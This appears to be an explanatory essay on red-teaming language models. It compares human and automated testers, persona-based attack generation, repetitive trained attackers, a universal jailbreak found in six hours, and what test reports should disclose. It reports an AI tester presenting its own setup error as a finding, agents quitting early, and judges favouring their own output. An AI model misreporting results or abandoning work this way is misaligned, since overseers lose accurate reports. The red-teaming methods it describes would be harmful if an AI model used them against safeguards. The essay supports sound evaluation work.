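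Checking can be distressing too. Feffer and colleagues had to read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed answers from their automated tests. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could also give people fewer opportunities to develop the red-teaming skills they need to notice the software's mistakes.

### What people still choose

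Somebody has to decide which harms the attacker looks for, which examples it starts from and what the judge counts as harmful. Many developers borrow these choices from the same few sources. One is HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that its categories come from earlier lists of harms such as violence, hate and self-harm. Tava used HarmBench's classifier as the judge, Feffer and colleagues used its scoring instructions, and a study of AI "personas" described below used its prompts as starting examples. A kind of harm that HarmBench's creators left out could therefore go untested in all three studies.

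A judging model learns from labelled answers or follows written scoring rules. If the people who labelled the answers thought "ceca" was a harmless abbreviation, the model may pass it every time, whereas a human rater who makes the same mistake affects only the answers that person reads.

Training the attacker on the verdicts can make the mistake worse. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) explains that when some attacks on a goal succeed and others fail, training favours the successes and discourages the failures. An attack that produced a slur the judge didn't recognise would count as a failure, so the attacker would become less likely to try similar attacks.

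People also write the attacker's instructions. To measure how much these instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues adapted ones written for human testers in five real exercises. They made 45 versions, which named different harms in more or less detail, and had an AI attacker write 100 attacks from each. They sent every attack to five models and got 20,812 usable answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
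|---|---|
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines the harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The figures for examples and definitions are less certain than the large number of answers suggests, because whether a version included them depended entirely on which of the five original exercises it came from, and those exercises differed in many other ways. The evidence about the organiser's choice of harm is better, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Switching from one broad area of harm to another typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching to a different target model (1.31).

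More precise instructions didn't always help. On one heavily protected model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they named a particular poison. An organiser who saw just the lower figure might think the model was safer than it was.

### Do AI testers find more than people?

The largest direct comparison comes from Dreadnode, a security company that runs an online collection of red-teaming puzzles. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of the work, and 47.6% of the time when they did everything by hand.

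That doesn't show that automation would have helped the others. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably already know more about chatbots. The way the researchers sorted the sessions may also have widened the gap. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which put people who gave up almost immediately into the manual group. Many of the "automated" solutions came from people who switched between typing prompts and running a script. These hybrid efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, and fully automated ones 76.9%.

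Automation did best on puzzles suited to systematic search. On some that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster. But every puzzle had a solution that a computer could verify. None required noticing that a reply was insulting or that medical advice was subtly wrong, so the comparison covers only the ability to elicit a known kind of failure.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why comparisons like this are generally difficult. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average human success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. Software can also make thousands of attempts for the price of one human attempt, so it may find more faults per dollar even if its success rate per attempt is low.

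The choice of testing software also affects what is found. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compares three automated testers on the same four AI agents. They found 192, 105 and 27 harmful scenarios. The tester that found 27 had tried a wider range of the agents' tools than the one that found 105, so trying more tools didn't guarantee finding more harmful scenarios. A developer that reports "automated red-teaming" without naming the software omits information as important as the make-up of a human team.

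### Why trained attackers become repetitive

An automated attacker's attacks can become less varied as it becomes more successful. Tava measured how much the attacks on a given goal differed in meaning before and after training. By the end of the three runs, the differences had shrunk by 37 to 39%, while the share of attacks that worked on the original chatbot had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

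The reward is a likely explanation, because the attacker earned the same credit for repeating a successful idea as for finding a new one, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers earned the same for a reused template. Variety increased early in two of the runs, so a developer might preserve some of it by stopping sooner, but would get fewer successful attacks. Tava's experiment used small models and measured variety on only 26 goals, and a more capable attacker might behave differently.

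*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that training did not make successful attacks more varied. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on goals like the ones it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. An automated tester can therefore do very well on the harms its developers thought of but only slightly better than an untrained model on the rest.

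### Can an AI model stand in for a missing tester?

If a trained attacker is too repetitive, an organiser can ask it to write as different people. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model descriptions of imaginary people and had it rewrite up to 150 harmful prompts from each person's point of view. Some personas were experts with a motive for causing harm, and others were ordinary users. The table gives averages across six target models. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when prompts share fewer words.

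| Persona | Attacks that succeeded | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated to suit each prompt | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each prompt | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, and generating new personas for each prompt increased variety. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly worse than no persona. Deng and colleagues think a persona's motives matter more for success, while details such as age, job and family mostly change the setting and vocabulary.

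The variety score can't show whether the personas found different kinds of failure. All the prompts began as HarmBench examples, so a yoga instructor and a political strategist might ask for the same forbidden thing in different words. GPT-4o also wrote the attacks, judged the answers and served as one of the targets, so a blind spot about some kind of harm could have affected every step.

Eleven professional AI testers then tried the tool. One said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than its members. This is a serious limitation if the tool is meant to replace people a developer failed to recruit. A model told to write as a Singaporean may produce an American's idea of a Singaporean, and nobody will notice the mistake if the organiser has no Singaporean to ask.

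The tool was more useful as a source of ideas. The testers wrote personas, read the prompts the model produced from them and improved those prompts by hand. All of them said the model's prompts gave them ideas they would not have thought of. Testers who edited more prompts tended to have more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer. With only 11 people this is only a hint, but it favours having a person develop a few ideas over having software generate many personas.

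Some testers also found it easier to explore harmful subjects through a fictional person. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. But less personal prompts may also be less like what real users write. Deng and colleagues recommend asking people with relevant experience to review personas or help write them, and reporting both the personas that elicited harm and those that didn't.

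### What Epoch AI's results imply for AI testers

More capable models might be better at thinking of new things to test. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the results of giving six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

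Reusing known attacks can be useful in red-teaming, because developers need to know whether old attacks still work on a new model, and software can check this far more cheaply than people can. But an AI tester that recombines published attacks is unlikely to discover a kind of harm nobody has written about, and its results will increasingly resemble those of a benchmark.

AI models' preference for their own work is a bigger worry when they are used as judges. Suppose a developer receives 500 fault reports, 450 from software and 50 from people, and has an AI model choose the 20 most important for engineers to fix. If the model favours reports that resemble its own writing, it may leave out the few that describe something new. The developer can check for this by removing any sign of who wrote each report, asking several people to rank a sample, and comparing their ranking with the model's.

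AI testers can also mistake their own errors for results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and the AI reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. An AI tester could similarly treat empty replies as refusals and report that an unsafe model was safe.

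AI agents also don't always keep working for as long as they can. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two agents stopped with hours left and more than half of one budget unspent. They had given up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When they reviewed their own work and found weaknesses, they mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

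None of these tasks was red-teaming, and models are improving quickly. Epoch AI removed basic charts from its tests because a model could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. In 2026, nearly all of the curl project's bug reports involved AI and most were accurate, though a programmer can confirm a bug by running code. AI testers will probably help most where a computer or an expert can check the result, and least where the developer doesn't yet know what a bad answer looks like.

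### Should testers choose their own topics?

People still have to cover what the software misses, and an organiser can often improve a human test without hiring anybody else. Imagine 100 testers with four hours each and a list of 20 topics. One topic is so dull that testers who choose freely spend only 1% of their time on it. Each hour on that topic has a 5% chance of exposing a particular fault. (The numbers are invented.)

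| How the organiser divides 400 hours | Hours on the dull topic | Chance of finding the fault | Hours free for other ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers choose everything | 4 | 19% | As many as testers like |
| Equal time for every topic | 20 | 64% | None |
| Three-quarters assigned, the rest free | At least 15 | At least 54% | 100 |

Assigning topics takes almost no effort, because software can draw them at random, as it did for STAR. But dividing all the testing time equally among assigned topics leaves none for anything the organiser didn't think of. Assigning most of the hours and leaving the rest free keeps much of the benefit and lets testers explore other topics. Testers also need to be able to decline an assigned topic without losing pay, and the organiser should record when they do.

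### Recruiting for what the team lacks

A quota reserves places for people with a certain background or skill. If one person in 50 reads Singaporean forums, an organiser who recruits at random needs about 500 testers to get ten who do. At $200 each for a day's work, that would cost $100,000. Paying 500 people $1 each to answer a screening question, and then hiring the ten who qualify, would cost $2,500.

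Such quotas make the most sense for languages, countries and professions, which indicate what testers know better than age, sex or ethnicity do. Demographic quotas are a cruder fallback and can be hard to fill, as STAR's organisers found.

Newcomers can help when experienced testers run out of ideas, as many bounty hunters seem to, but they need time to learn. In Dreadnode's data, 41% of users never solved a puzzle. A team of only beginners would have many ideas about what to try but would have little success getting them to work.

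An organiser could ask newcomers to work alone at first, then pair them with veterans who can develop their best ideas. If they start together, the newcomers may copy the veterans' habits. The main drawback is that coaching takes veterans away from testing. Nobody seems to have compared this arrangement with either group working alone, so for now it is only a sensible experiment.

### When is a second team worth the money?

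A second team can find serious faults quickly. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

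Six hours of work is very little compared with the harm a universal jailbreak could do, although the figure excludes the time the institute spent building its expertise. The case shows that a developer should plan for a second round of testing, because once it changes the safeguards, earlier results no longer describe the product people will use. It doesn't show that OpenAI's testers had missed the jailbreak, because they might not have tested the same version.

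A cheaper option is to split one team in half, keep the halves apart until both have reported, and compare their findings. The less the findings overlap, the more faults probably remain undiscovered. But two halves with the same recruiter and instructions will miss many of the same faults. Feffer and colleagues' results suggest that an independent team should write its own instructions as well as its own prompts.

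For an ordinary release, assigning testers most of their topics and screening for a few missing skills would probably do the most good for the money. A second independent team is easier to justify when one missed fault could be catastrophic.

### What should a red-team report disclose?

Readers can't judge how thorough a test was from the number of faults alone. They need to know the testers' languages and experience, the hours spent on each topic, and who declined or left to estimate whether anyone would have tried a subject. Pay, time limits and access to the model help show how hard testers tried to elicit a fault. The judges' backgrounds affect whether they recognised a fault, and the reporting rules determine whether it counted. The overlap between testers' findings gives some idea of how many faults remain.

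Few public reports contain all of this. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works on red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated methods. Some published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers propose disclosing 13 features of an exercise, including the participants' expertise, the time limit, the incentives and the method of judging. Their list covers how instructions vary, so it doesn't include how many people refused or whether different testers found the same faults.

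Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must report to the EU's AI Office on how they evaluated their most capable models, and must use evaluators with suitable expertise, time and access. The public may see only a summary. The chapter concentrates on very large risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so a company could follow it without testing for regional slurs. The chapter also doesn't specifically require a count of refusals or a list of languages that nobody tested.

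System cards vary in what they disclose about testing. OpenAI's admission in 2023 that GPT-4's testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries was unusually helpful. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is also useful because it shows how little effort an expert team needed. To judge what a team is likely to have missed, readers need to know both who the testers were and how much effort they put into the same test.

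A fuller disclosure could fit on one page. This one describes an invented test of a chatbot before its release in Singapore:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | 210 people invited through a labour platform and local community groups |
| Refusals and departures | 130 did not reply, 14 declined after reading the content warning, and 6 left early, 4 of them while testing self-harm |
| Testers who finished | 60, of whom 12 write Singlish daily, 9 write Malay and 6 write Tamil |
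| Pay | $30 an hour, with full pay for anyone who stopped early and no bonus for faults |
| Hours by topic | Hate speech 160, medical advice 120, privacy 100, financial advice 80, self-harm 20 |
| Not tested | Voice, images, conversations in Chinese, effects of use over several weeks |
| Instructions | Published in full, apart from examples about self-harm |
| Judges | Two of 10 raters, chosen at random, for each report; 3 of the 10 are Singaporean |
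| Distinct faults accepted | 48, of which 30 had one finder, 10 had two and 8 had three or more |
| Use of AI | A model wrote variations on testers' prompts; people judged every answer |
| After the test | Developer fixed 41 faults and left 7 open; nobody has retested the final version |

There are enough Singlish speakers that, if each had a 30% chance of reporting the "ceca" insult, the chance of at least one report would be almost 99%. The judging is weaker than the recruitment, because a randomly chosen pair of raters has a 47% chance of including no Singaporean, and such a pair might reject the report. The organiser could fix this without recruiting anyone else by sending reports about local language to the three Singaporean raters.

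Self-harm got only 4% of the hours, and most of the people who left early had been testing it, so a clean result on that subject is weak evidence of safety. Thirty faults were each found by only one person and 10 by two people, so the formula for unseen failures suggests that at least 45 remain. A Chinese-speaking user would also learn that nobody had tested the chatbot in Chinese.

Developers have good reasons not to publish every detail. Attackers could use a list of untested subjects to decide where to start, and in a small team, a description such as "Tamil-speaking nurse" might identify a tester. A developer can give the complete record to a regulator or an independent evaluator and publish broader categories, such as the number of testers who work in health care. It should also ask testers for permission before publishing anything about their backgrounds.

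Most of this information is easy to collect if the organiser plans for it. Software can log the hours, and a short form can ask about languages, experience and reasons for leaving. It may be impossible to recover later, as Anthropic found in 2022 when it could not match the anonymous attacks in its data to the people who had answered its survey.
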